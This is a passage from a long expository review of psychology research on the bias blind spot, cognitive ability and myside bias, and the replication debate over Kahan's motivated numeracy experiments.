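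Hearing the recording made no difference to the observers. They found the recorded thoughts genuine, but still saw more bias than the test-takers did. This counts against the simple theory that people judge others by their behaviour only because they don't know what others are thinking. The observers apparently considered the thoughts weak evidence, and they had reason to, since only 3 of the 27 test-takers had voiced any suspicion that they might be biased. With so few test-takers, though, the second correlation could plausibly be anything from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the contrast between observers and test-takers is less certain than it looks.

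One experiment tested whether people use their feelings as a sign of bias. Students at a selective university read that their university might deduct 20% from the score of every applicant from the north-eastern United States. Nearly all of them disliked the plan, but those from the north-east were also annoyed by it, and the researchers expected them to take the annoyance as a sign that they weren't objective. The experimenter told some students that the questionnaire's purple paper had been irritating people. North-easterners who heard this rated themselves as less biased than those who didn't, presumably because they blamed the paper for their mood. The difference barely reached statistical significance.

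In the most direct test, Pronin and Kugler had some students read an article about how poorly introspection reveals the causes of behaviour. Then, in what they believed was a separate experiment, the students compared their own susceptibility to bias with that of their classmates. Those who had read the article rated themselves as no less biased than their classmates, while students who had read about something else showed the usual blind spot. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed what students believed about introspection. It doesn't show that reading the article made the students less biased.

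Mandel and colleagues then tried to replicate the finding about strategies with a much larger sample. Their second experiment asked 404 people about six biases. Two were social, and the other four came from research on reasoning, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. People rated themselves and the average respondent in separate parts of the session, in random order and with other tasks in between, so that they would be less likely to compare the two directly. The blind spot survived this change, at 4.36 for the self and 4.84 for others (d = 0.40). For each bias, people also rated from 1 to 7 how much they had used each strategy:

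| | Judging oneself | Judging others |
|---|---|---|
| Getting inside the person's head | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Considering how people in general behave | 4.67 | 4.80 |

Pronin and Kugler had found that people relied mainly on introspection to judge their own bias and on behaviour to judge other people's. In the replication, people relied mainly on behaviour for both, though slightly less for themselves. Those who favoured introspection more for themselves than for others tended to have a larger blind spot, but the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. It was no longer significant after Mandel and colleagues controlled for reasoning scores and actively open-minded thinking.

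These results count against some versions of the theory more than others. If almost everyone trusts introspection to the same degree, that trust could create a gap in almost everyone's ratings and still explain very little about why one person's gap is bigger than another's. The measure is also odd because people had to introspect to find out how they had reached a judgment, and according to the theory, introspection is bad at this. Considering "the way that people in general tend to behave" also isn't the same as looking at one's own record. The manager could think hard about how people respond to bonuses without ever counting how often she has rejected an unwelcome report.

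People may also define bias differently for themselves than for others. Pronin and Kugler asked students whether being biased after a roulette wheel had landed on red four times in a row would mean thinking that black was due or placing an unusually large bet on black. When the question was about themselves, 68% chose the thought, but only 42% did when it was about someone called Linda. A manager might define her own bias as wanting to decide in favour of her bonus, but a colleague's as a pattern of decisions that favour the colleague. She could be sincere about both and still be applying two standards.

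### Explaining disagreement by other people's bias

Naive realism offers a different explanation for the gap. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2004 theoretical paper by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, starts from the fact that people sometimes disagree. If a person attributes these disagreements to the other side's bias, over the years she will collect many examples of other people's bias and hardly any of her own, so she may conclude that she is generally less biased than other people.

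Public reactions to the American presidential election of 2000 fit the pattern. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 94% of George W. Bush's supporters thought the Supreme Court's ruling on the Florida recount was fair, compared with 17% of Al Gore's. Two thirds of Gore's supporters and about a third of Bush's thought the judges' personal political views had influenced the ruling.

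People sometimes admit that they have a stake in a question but think it helps them see the question better. Ehrlinger and colleagues approached 68 people at campus events about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and asked Jewish, Arab and Muslim students whether a personal connection to the region was more likely to give someone an illuminating perspective or a biased one. Both sides thought the connection distorted their opponents' views more than their own. The Arab and Muslim students considered their own connection a source of insight, while the Jewish students considered theirs neither a help nor a hindrance.

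The researchers found the same thing with a much smaller grievance. Cornell reserved a new weight room for varsity athletes, who represent the university, and kept out intramural athletes, who play against other students there. Seventy-five athletes imagined a student committee on whether to open the room to everyone, and marked on a 16-centimetre line whether a member's own status would help or hinder clear thinking. Measured from the middle of the line, with positive numbers for help, the averages were:

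| | About a varsity athlete | About an intramural athlete |
|---|---|---|
| Varsity athletes' answers | 2.41 | −4.22 |
| Intramural athletes' answers | −2.14 | 0.90 |

Each column contains two opposite opinions about the same kind of person, so at least one side must be wrong, and the answers don't show which.

Participants in this experiment judged only other people, so introspection can't directly explain why a varsity athlete trusts another varsity athlete's thinking. Ehrlinger and colleagues suggest, however, that people may look into their own minds and assume that their allies' minds are similar. The results fit naive realism better, since each side trusted the people likely to agree with it. Loyalty to one's own group could also explain them, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

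People with a stake in an issue sometimes know more about it than people without one. A parent of a diabetic child understands the disease in a way most politicians don't, but may still overrate the case for spending public money on it. Likewise, the manager's two years with her battery might make her both better informed and less impartial than an outsider.

### Flattering oneself, and people one likes

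The simplest explanation is vanity. People like to think well of themselves, and bias sounds bad.

In 2002, Pronin and colleagues tried to show that vanity alone doesn't explain why people see themselves as less biased than others. Six psychology students rated 16 biases on how badly each reflects on a person and how aware people eventually become of having shown it. Airport travellers were more likely to claim they were less prone than others to a bias if it reflected badly on a person (r = 0.70) or if people tend not to notice it in themselves (r = −0.42 with awareness). But all but two of the 16 biases were either both unflattering and unnoticed or neither, so the data couldn't show which feature mattered. Pronin and colleagues argue that the two features are linked because people who notice an ugly habit in themselves try to stop it, and if they can't, they decide that everyone has it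 and that it isn't so bad.

The better argument against vanity as the explanation for the blind spot was that students readily admitted to procrastination and fear of public speaking. The replication weakened that argument because its American participants rated themselves lower than others on those traits too. The gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others was still larger for biases, as the introspection theory predicts, but this might be because being biased sounds worse than being afraid of public speaking.

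A newer finding is also hard to explain by vanity in the narrow sense. In the first of the three experiments in *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026), Walker and colleagues had people compare themselves with someone they knew and liked, someone they knew and disliked, and the average respondent. People rated themselves considerably less biased than the disliked person and the average respondent, but not less biased than the person they liked. In the other two experiments, Democrats and Republicans rated themselves somewhat less biased than members of their own party and much less biased than members of the other party.

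People seem to judge anyone they like favourably, including themselves. They didn't claim to be less biased than their friends, as they should have if they only wanted to look better than others. Walker and colleagues report that people's feelings about the other person statistically accounted for the differences in the gap between self-ratings and ratings of others. But people may dislike someone because he seems unfair, so this doesn't show whether the dislike or the judgement of bias comes first. Some of the disliked people may also have been more biased than the liked ones.

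Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) found that people recognise more of their own bias when an algorithm displays it than when they display it themselves. Both main explanations predict this, because people cannot use introspection to judge an algorithm and few feel insulted when one is called biased.

### What the question itself suggests

Mandel and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Before people answer a typical item, they read that psychologists have found some tendency in "people". They then rate how strongly the average person shows it. Those who trust the researchers will choose a fairly high number. They may give themselves a lower one, because the researchers have told them nothing about themselves in particular. They would then score as having a blind spot without being under any illusion about their own minds. Mandel and colleagues call this the conversational processes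 hypothesis, because in ordinary conversation people assume that what they hear is true and relevant.

Mandel and colleagues derived two predictions from this hypothesis. Ratings of others should vary less than self-ratings, because everyone has received the same information about others, and most ratings of others should be above the midpoint of the scale. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, the standard deviation was 0.97 for ratings of others and 1.27 for self-ratings. In the same experiment, 74% of people gave others an average rating above the midpoint, while 50% gave themselves one. In the second experiment, those percentages were 78% and 62%. The researchers conclude that this hypothesis did best of the three they examined.

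However, neither prediction is a demanding test. If people rate others higher on average for any reason, more of the ratings of others will usually fall above the midpoint. Self-ratings should also vary more regardless, because the respondents are 653 different people describing themselves, while "the average survey respondent" is one imaginary person about whom they may have similar ideas. The experiments didn't include a direct test, which would change what the item says about people and check whether the ratings change.

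The wording of the 14 items allows a rough check of whether people were mainly repeating what they had read. Seven items attribute the tendency to "some people", and the other seven leave out "some", as in "research has found that people will make irrational decisions". If people were mainly repeating this, they should rate others higher on the second set. In Mandel's first experiment, the average rating of others was 4.78 for the "some people" items and 4.70 for the rest. The average gap between ratings of self and others was 0.49 for the "some people" items and 0.55 for the rest. The items also differ in content, so this can't rule the hypothesis out, but the ratings show no sign of a large effect.

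The 2002 surveys don't settle this either. After their first survey, Pronin and colleagues changed "people" to "some people" to reduce this pressure, and the gap fell from 1.44 to 0.80 in the next survey. But that survey also asked about the average classmate instead of the average American, which could also have narrowed the gap.

Mandel and colleagues find more support for the conversational account in the first survey, where students also rated one of their parents. The students rated the parent about as biased as themselves and less biased than the average American. On this account, that is because a student knows her parent well and does not need to rely on a statement about people in general. But most students are also fond of their parents, which could also explain the ratings. The experiment by Walker and colleagues helps separate familiarity from fondness, because people know a disliked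 acquaintance as an individual too, and they still rated him as much more biased than themselves.

Several other results are hard to explain by the wording. Ehrlinger and colleagues compared students who had just made predictions with students who only imagined making them, but both groups rated themselves and had read the same description. In the experiment with the article on introspection, both groups compared themselves with their classmates, and only one showed a gap. The observers in the social intelligence study judged a specific person's response to a specific score.

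The objection probably explains part of the gap on questionnaires, where people compare themselves with a stranger they know only from the item. It is also a good reason not to treat one point on the scale as one point of self-deception. Mandel and colleagues go further and suggest that if the gap mostly reflects sensible inferences about the question, training people to reduce it would be wasted effort. That would be true of training that only changed how people fill in the questionnaire. Such training wouldn't help a student who dismisses a test because she failed it and, when asked, sees no connection.

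## Correlations between cognitive ability, bias and the blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than others, but people who do well on reasoning tests might have better grounds for thinking so. Psychologists have checked this by giving people such tests and measuring their biases, their blind-spot scores, or both. People with more cognitive ability make fewer of some reasoning errors, but they show about as much myside bias as everyone else, at least among university students. Several studies also found that they have slightly larger blind spots, though one found the reverse on some measures.

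### Ordinary reasoning errors

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it; the framing effect, where people react differently to a battery described as passing 90% of its tests than to one described as failing 10%; and the sunk-cost effect, where people keep spending on a project because they have already spent a lot.

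In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found four errors that abler people made less often:

- Denominator neglect is preferring a bowl with 8 winning tickets in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10, because 8 is more than 1.
- Probability matching happens when, for example, a die has four red faces and two green ones, and someone guesses red on about two thirds of the rolls. She'll be right 56% of the time, but if she always guessed red she would be right 67% of the time.
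- Belief bias is rejecting the earlier argument about cigarettes and health because the conclusion is false, even though it follows from the premises.
- Matching bias shows up in a puzzle where four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and a rule says that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people would turn over A and 4 to test the rule, because the rule mentions vowels and even numbers. They should turn over A and 7.

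All four problems give the person everything she needs to catch her mistake, but framing problems often don't. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, the same research group adds that framing, anchoring and several other effects are largely independent of intelligence when different people see different versions of the problem. Someone who reads that a battery passes 90% of its tests doesn't know that another participant read about a 10% failure rate, so she has no sign that the wording matters. Stanovich thinks people usually see only one version of a problem in ordinary life too.

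When each participant sees only one version of a problem, researchers can't measure how much the wording affected any one person. They have to check whether the gap between the two groups is smaller among people of higher ability. Small interactions like this are easy to miss, so some of the biases that Stanovich and West call uncorrelated with ability may be weakly related to it.

Mandel and colleagues found some evidence in their second experiment that people with higher cognitive ability are less biased. Participants rated themselves and others, took a ten-question ability test, and answered one problem for each of the six biases, in one of two versions. People who scored higher on the test showed less belief bias, anchoring and outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. Ability made no detectable difference to the halo effect,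 self-serving bias or the conjunction fallacy, an example of which is judging a battery fire caused by a cheap charger to be more likely than a battery fire of any kind.

The regression results imply that the gap between the two versions of the outcome problem was about two thirds smaller among people one standard deviation above the average in ability than among people one standard deviation below it. The gaps for belief bias and anchoring were only about a quarter smaller, so the anchor still strongly affected people of higher ability.

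The belief bias result agrees with the one from 2008, but the anchoring result doesn't. Stanovich and West's summary lists outcome bias among the biases unrelated to ability, but Mandel and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence of a relation.

Part of the trouble is that these biases have little in common. In *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić looked for a single trait of rationality behind performance on several bias tasks. They found some evidence of a weak one, and numeracy and actively open-minded thinking explained most of it.

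*The Role of Dispositional Intuitive versus Deliberative Thinking* reports that general cognitive ability explains only a modest share of the differences in how well people do on bias problems, and that cognitive reflection predicts those differences more consistently. Tests of cognitive reflection use questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, including plenty who could do the sum but don't check their first answer. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the correct answer is 5 cents.

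Most of this research uses students or online volunteers, but a study published in 2025 used a representative sample of people over 50 in England. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* reports that participants estimated their chances of living to various ages, and the researcher compared these estimates with official life tables. After the researcher controlled for differences in health and lifestyle, the estimates of people with low IQs were more than twice as inaccurate as those of people in the top 2.5%. This is good evidence that ability goes with accuracy on a question people care about, but weaker evidence about bias, since inaccurate estimates can still be unbiased on average.

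### Myside bias

Cognitive ability seems to help much less when people have an opinion to defend. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed several kinds of experiments and found very little relation between intelligence and the size of myside bias.

In some of these experiments, Klaczynski and colleagues had people criticise flawed studies, some of which supported their opinions and some of which didn't. People with more verbal ability gave better criticisms of both kinds. But participants were generally harsher on the studies they disagreed with, and this difference was about as large among people with more verbal ability as among those with less. Similarly, a more able manager at the bicycle company would find more faults in both battery reports but still be less critical of the one whose conclusion they liked.

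Perkins and colleagues asked people to list arguments about an issue. More intelligent people listed more arguments in total, but intelligence had much less to do with how many they listed against their own position. Toplak and Stanovich measured the imbalance between arguments for and against a person's own position, on questions such as whether people should be allowed to sell their organs, and found no correlation with ability. Their result does not support the idea that ability makes people more one-sided, which the Perkins study might suggest and which Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts for people who reason alone.

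Stanovich and West also studied opinions that university students already held, in work first published in 2007. Smokers were less likely than other students to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to accept that alcohol is bad for health. Very religious students were more likely to think that religion makes people honest. The researchers found gaps like these on 15 issues, and none of the gaps was smaller among students of higher ability than among those of lower ability.

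These gaps are only a rough measure of bias. Someone who already thinks alcohol is harmless has less reason to cut down, so the belief may come before the drinking. A religious student may also know many honest religious people. The results don't show that abler drinkers engage in motivated reasoning about alcohol, but they are evidence against the idea that drinkers and abstainers disagree mainly because some of them can't follow the evidence. If that were the main reason, the abler students should have disagreed less.

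In another experiment, Stanovich and West told participants that a certain car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. One group read that it was a German car and that the United States was considering a ban. The other group read that it was a Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering a ban. In the first group, 78.4% supported the ban, compared with 51.4% in the second. Some of this gap may not be bias, since an American might reasonably hesitate to tell Germany which cars to ban. But the gap was no smaller among people above the median in cognitive ability than among those below it.

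Most participants in these studies were university students, and their similar ability scores would have shrunk the correlations. If ability and myside bias had a correlation of −0.30 in the whole population and students' ability scores were half as spread out, the correlation among students would be about −0.16. But the narrow range of scores can't fully explain the weak correlations, because several were zero, as Stanovich and colleagues point out. A strong relation among students therefore looks unlikely. We can conclude much less from these studies about people with below-average ability, who rarely took part.

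Myside bias may not always be a fault. *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, 2025) reports three studies in which people with more intellectual humility and more actively open-minded thinking showed stronger myside bias. These people also judged arguments for their own side more accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that these people had already thought carefully about the issues.

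This would fit the earlier calculation in which a reader with good grounds for a belief rightly distrusts a study that contradicts it. But a person can judge her own side's arguments accurately and still judge the other side's unfairly. Humility and open-mindedness also differ from cognitive ability, so these studies don't show that more able people have better reasons for their myside bias.

### The blind spot

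West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, asked whether abler people are more willing to admit to bias. In two studies, participants rated themselves and other people on classic reasoning biases, such as anchoring. The researchers measured what they called cognitive sophistication with a cognitive reflection test, students' self-reported scores on the SAT (an American university admission test), and two questionnaires, one on actively open-minded thinking and one on enjoyment of mental effort.

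All four measures had small positive correlations with the blind spot, so the more sophisticated students tended to claim a slightly bigger advantage over other people in avoiding bias. West and colleagues also tested how strongly the students showed some of the biases, and found that this was generally unrelated to the four measures or to the students' blind spots. For example, a student who claimed to be unusually resistant to anchoring was about as easily anchored as anyone else.

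Jonah Lehrer's 2012 New Yorker article on this research, "Why Smart People Are Stupid", helped to spread the idea that clever people are more biased. He wrote that "intelligence seems to make things worse". In a LessWrong discussion, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a commenter objected that West and colleagues had made a much narrower claim. They had found that clever people are no less prone to the blind spot, and they state twice in their paper that most other biases are less common among people with more ability. A larger blind spot doesn't mean that someone does worse on the bias problems, and the abler students in this research generally didn't.

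Scopelliti and colleagues got different results with their 14-item scale. Of the 559 Americans they asked for SAT scores, 248 gave them. Blind-spot scores did not correlate significantly with verbal scores (r = 0.10) and correlated weakly and negatively with maths scores (r = −0.13). In a separate group of 101 people, those who did better on a 12-question test of cognitive reflection had smaller blind spots (r = −0.23), the opposite of what West and colleagues found. More educated people had smaller blind spots too.

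Another 100 people completed tests of decision-making competence, which included resisting sunk costs and following the rules of probability. Their scores had no significant relation to their blind spots. Such tests do seem to have practical relevance, since Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that low decision-making competence predicts bankruptcy and other bad outcomes in adults. Random noise in the blind-spot scores isn't a good explanation for the weak correlations, because scores taken eight days apart had a correlation of 0.80.

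The verbal result conflicts less with the others than it seems to, because with 248 people, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.02 to 0.22. The results for maths and cognitive reflection are harder to reconcile with those of West and colleagues. Mandel and colleagues suggested that the results might differ because West and colleagues asked about reasoning biases, while Scopelliti and colleagues asked mostly about social ones. However, Mandel's first experiment used Scopelliti's 14 items and still found a positive correlation with ability, so the choice of biases can't be the whole explanation.

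Both studies used self-reported SAT scores, which people may misremember or exaggerate. Those who exaggerate might also deny being biased, which would produce a positive correlation between reported scores and the blind spot even if real ability had nothing to do with it. Some evidence from Scopelliti and colleagues makes this plausible. They asked 102 people how familiar they were with various musicians, films and world leaders, some of which didn't exist. The more readily people claimed to recognise the items, the larger their blind spots were, with a correlation of about 0.25 in size.

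Mandel and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people an ability test with verbal and matrix problems in both experiments, so exaggerated scores can't explain the correlation they found between ability and the blind spot. The correlation was weak, at 0.20 in each experiment. In the first, someone one standard deviation above average in ability would be expected to rate others about 0.73 points higher than herself on the seven-point scale. Someone one standard deviation below average would still be expected to have a blind spot, with a gap of about 0.33 points.

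The two identical correlations came about in different ways:

| Correlation of ability with | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rating of one's own bias | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Rating of others' bias | −0.02 | 0.20 |

In the first experiment, people with higher cognitive ability rated themselves as less biased than those with lower ability did, while the two groups rated others about the same. In the second, the two groups rated themselves about the same, but the higher-ability group rated others as more biased. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The second experiment used different biases, separated the two sets of ratings, and had people do the ability test and the bias problems beforehand, and any of these changes might explain the different results. Higher-ability people may also have been more willing to believe the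 researchers' statements about how people behave, which would raise their ratings of others without any self-flattery.

People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a self-reported willingness to consider evidence against one's beliefs, also had larger blind spots, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.19. They were slightly more likely to say that other people are more biased than they are, though they may have been right.

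### Whether abler people are right about themselves

In Mandel's second experiment, people with higher cognitive ability did better on three of the six bias problems, so they had some grounds for claiming to be less biased. If that claim reflected a real difference, people with a larger blind spot about a particular bias should have shown less of that bias. This happened only for the halo effect. With six separate tests at the usual significance threshold, the probability of at least one such result by chance is about one in four.

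Mandel and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to test whether people with higher cognitive ability had larger blind spots because they were less biased. They ran it on the three biases that were weaker among these people, found no significant evidence of this for any of them, and concluded that "we must reject the cognitive sophistication hypothesis".

That conclusion is too strong for the measures they used. Each person answered one version of one problem for each bias, and the researchers scored her bias by how far her answer was from the average answer to the other version. Someone who gave a low estimate after seeing a low anchor may have been influenced by it, or may have already thought the number was low. A measure this crude could easily miss a modest relation.

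Even with better measures, real differences in bias would probably explain less than half of the correlation between ability and the blind spot. Suppose ability correlated at −0.3 with bias, bias correlated at −0.3 with the blind spot, and ability affected the blind spot only by making people less biased. Ability and the blind spot would then correlate at −0.3 × −0.3 = 0.09, whereas the observed correlation was 0.20.

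The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the charitable reading. In the second experiment, abler people were less biased on three of the problems, but their ratings of their own bias were no lower than those of less able people. People who claimed a large advantage over others on one bias also tended to claim one on the rest, including biases unrelated to ability. They seem to have thought of themselves as less biased in general, rather than having a sense of which particular errors they avoid.

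People with high cognitive ability might get this impression because they know they are intelligent. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a meta-analysis of 115 samples with nearly 37,000 people, found a correlation of 0.30 between people's estimates of their own intelligence and their scores on intelligence tests. Someone who knows she is good at reasoning may assume that this protects her against bias in general. None of these studies tested that explanation, and it fits the first of Mandel's experiments better than the second. If it is right, a clever manager may trust her reading of the two battery reports because she is good at reasoning problems, even though cognitive ability seems to do little to make people judge welcome and unwelcome evidence by the same standard.

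## Experiments on political data and numerical skill

In the studies of myside bias, more able people favoured their own side about as much as everyone else did. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues, instead reported that among Americans shown data on gun control, those who were best with numbers disagreed most along party lines. The paper circulated in 2013 and was published in 2017, and many researchers came to regard it as the strongest evidence that skill makes motivated reasoning worse. Other teams have mostly failed to find the same pattern.

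### The skin cream and the gun ban

The experiment relied on a problem that most people get wrong. Participants read that medical researchers had tested a new cream on people with skin rashes, and saw how many patients got better or worse with the cream and without it. They then had to say whether patients who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse. In one version the counts were:

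| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Patients who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. Of the users, 223 out of 298 (75%) got better, compared with 107 out of 128 non-users (84%). Participants didn't see the last column, and the cream looks effective without it, because about three times as many users got better as got worse, and about twice as many users as non-users got better. Participants had to turn the counts into rates to compare the groups, since far more patients used the cream than didn't.

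Kahan's team chose the numbers so that both usual shortcuts, comparing along the top row or down the left column, would give the wrong answer. They made another version by swapping the headings, so that 223 cream users got worse and 75 got better. In that version, 25% of users got better, compared with 16% of non-users, even though the cream looks harmful at first glance.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a problem about a city government considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Researchers had counted the cities where crime rose or fell, with and without such a ban. In one version, the rates showed that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban, and in the other, that it was more likely to fall. Each of the 1,111 American adults in the study saw only one of the four problems. They also answered nine numeracy questions and got 3.7 right on average.

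Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. Numeracy helped a great deal on the skin cream problem. There, 48% of people in the top half for numeracy were right, compared with 75% of those who got seven or more answers right on the numeracy test, about the top tenth. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well.

On the gun ban, people were more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate this advantage for people clearly to the left or right of centre. Among those with three correct answers on the numeracy test, it was 25 percentage points. Among those with seven, it was 45. The next table shows where the extra 20 points came from. Each figure is the model's estimate of how much more likely a person with seven correct answers was to solve the gun problem than a person with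 three:

| | Right answer suited the person's politics | Right answer went against them |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |

Numeracy helped people on both sides find an answer they would like, but gave them little, if any, help in finding one they wouldn't.

The science comprehension thesis predicts that the political gap will shrink as numeracy rises, but in this experiment it grew. The most numerate people could usually interpret this kind of data, as their answers to the skin cream problem showed, yet they were the most divided on guns. A government that tried to settle political disputes by teaching more people statistics might therefore make those disputes worse.

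Kahan and colleagues thought that highly numerate people had accepted their first impression of the data when it suited their politics and worked out the rates only when it didn't. When the correct answer favored their own side, less numerate people still chose it less often than more numerate people did. This gave the researchers grounds to reject a simpler explanation, that partisans ignored the numbers and picked whatever their side would prefer, because both groups would then have chosen that answer equally often.

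The result is less certain than its fame suggests. The margin of error on the extra 20 points was plus or minus 16, so the true figure could plausibly have been from 4 to 36. If only about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more on numeracy, that group had about 110 people, with fewer than 30 for each version of the problem. The estimates for highly numerate partisans therefore depend heavily on the pattern among the other participants.

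### The first attempts to repeat it

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, gave nine data problems to 76 students at Brown University and used 55 of them in their main analysis. The students did better when the data suited their politics. But among those who answered the problems in the ordinary way, this advantage was 25 points for the more numerate and 26 for the less numerate. Ballarini and Sloman wrote in their abstract that they had failed to replicate Kahan's effect.

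Kahan objected to the word "replicate". Only about 1% of the students called themselves conservative, and Ballarini and Sloman had conceded in the paper that their sample might be too small. The emails that followed appear in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Sloman first agreed that he and Ballarini hadn't failed to replicate any specific study of Kahan's. When Kahan asked for a correction, Sloman answered, "I stand by our report even if you don't like one of our verbs".

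Sloman also argued that having each student solve several problems helped make up for the small number of students. But as the psychologist Mark Brandt explained in a guest post on Kahan's website, extra problems mostly help in comparing a student's answers to one kind of problem with her answers to another. They help much less in comparing numerate students with less numerate ones, or liberals with conservatives, which requires more people and more varied ones.

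A commenter on Gelman's blog described a textbook example of the same mistake. A researcher tests about 60 people and finds a significant effect (p = .03). A second researcher tests about 20, gets p = .25 and announces a failure to replicate. If each compared two equal groups, their effects were nearly identical (d = 0.58 and d = 0.56), though the smaller study was less precise.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) tested a larger group of 746 people, mostly British, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. They replaced the gun ban with a stricter border policy that might make recent immigrants more or less radical. People's answers depended on their political outlook (p = .03 and .04 on two measures of it), but this effect didn't detectably vary with numeracy (p = .72 and .87).

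This null result is also weak evidence. Connor and colleagues had planned to test 1,600 people but could afford fewer than half of them. They calculated that their sample could reliably detect only an effect larger than the one they found for political outlook itself, so they could easily have missed a wider gap among more numerate participants. Unlike Kahan's participants, theirs were also asked to spend ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table.

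It is hard to say how many attempts succeeded because researchers define the effect differently. Connor and colleagues wrote that they had reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", meaning that politics affected people's answers. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count the same experiment as a failure because they use the phrase for the wider gap among numerate people. By their count, independent teams had produced one success, six failures and three mixed results.

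*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the supposedly mixed results, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021), as a failure to find the pattern. The two papers share three authors. The only independent replication that succeeded was Nurse and Grant's experiment on climate change with 504 Australians.

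Kahan and Peters also repeated the experiment themselves, with 1,596 people, and got the same result. That makes it harder to dismiss the first experiment as a fluke, although Connor and colleagues point out that a replication by another laboratory is more persuasive.

### A representative sample of Americans

Kahan and Peters blamed the failures on small convenience samples, which consist of whoever is easy to recruit, such as students or online volunteers. They argued that a fair test needed a large sample with the same mix of people as the American public. Their objection was reasonable. Connor's participants got an average of 5.37 of seven numeracy questions right, so few of them could have been very bad with numbers. Ballarini and Sloman had almost no conservatives to compare with their liberals.

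Stagnaro and colleagues ran the kind of test that Kahan and Peters had asked for. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits Americans by random sampling instead of taking volunteers. One of the original authors had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They preregistered the study and used a sample twice as large as the original.

Each person got one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. People stated their position on the topic, answered nine numeracy questions, and then saw Kahan's numbers presented as the results of a study of cities that had or hadn't adopted a policy. They had to say, for example, whether gun control had increased or decreased gun deaths.

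People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics (p < .001). This gap is much smaller than the 25 and 45 points in the original study, but those figures were for people clearly on the left or right, so the comparison is rough.

More numerate people were also more accurate. The slope relating numeracy to accuracy was 0.111 when the right answer suited people's politics and 0.110 when it didn't (p < .001 for both). If Kahan's account were right, the first slope should have been much steeper than the second. The interaction, which measures the difference between them, was 0.002 (p = .94). It was also close to zero among liberal Democrats (0.006, p = .879) and conservative Republicans (−0.001, p = .999).

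The results for individual topics are less consistent. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the interaction went the other way but wasn't significant (−0.11, p = .089). People in the lower half for numeracy were 19.2 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited them (p = .001), compared with 1.9 points in the upper half (p = .806). On taxes, the pattern looked more like the original, but it wasn't significant either (p = .069). The other three topics showed no significant interaction (all p > .3).

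The gun control result is not enough to conclude that numeracy protects people from bias. Roughly 470 people saw each topic, and with five topics, there were five opportunities for an interesting result to appear by chance. The result does count against the idea that Stagnaro and colleagues missed the original effect by averaging over too many issues.

### Party loyalty and prior belief

Sorting people by party also partly sorts them by belief. A Democrat who solves the gun problem only when the correct answer is that the ban reduces crime may be protecting her standing among other Democrats, or she may already believe that bans reduce crime.

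Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this objection in a 2021 paper, *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. It also applies to the numeracy result. If people who reason better also rely more on what they already believe about a topic, the gap between the parties would widen with numeracy even if nobody cared about their party. Kahan would then have found a real pattern but explained it incorrectly.

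Kahan's own data contain a hint of this. A person with average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to be right when the correct answer was that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise. Kahan and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggested that many people of all political outlooks doubted that a ban would work. If so, this ordinary belief affected the answers of people in the political middle about as much as politics affected those of the less numerate partisans.

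A reader with good reasons for a belief may sensibly distrust a study that contradicts it, as the earlier example with 340 studies showed. But participants here only had to say which group of cities was more likely to see crime rise, so distrusting the study doesn't justify a wrong answer. Someone in a hurry may instead answer the question of whether gun bans work.

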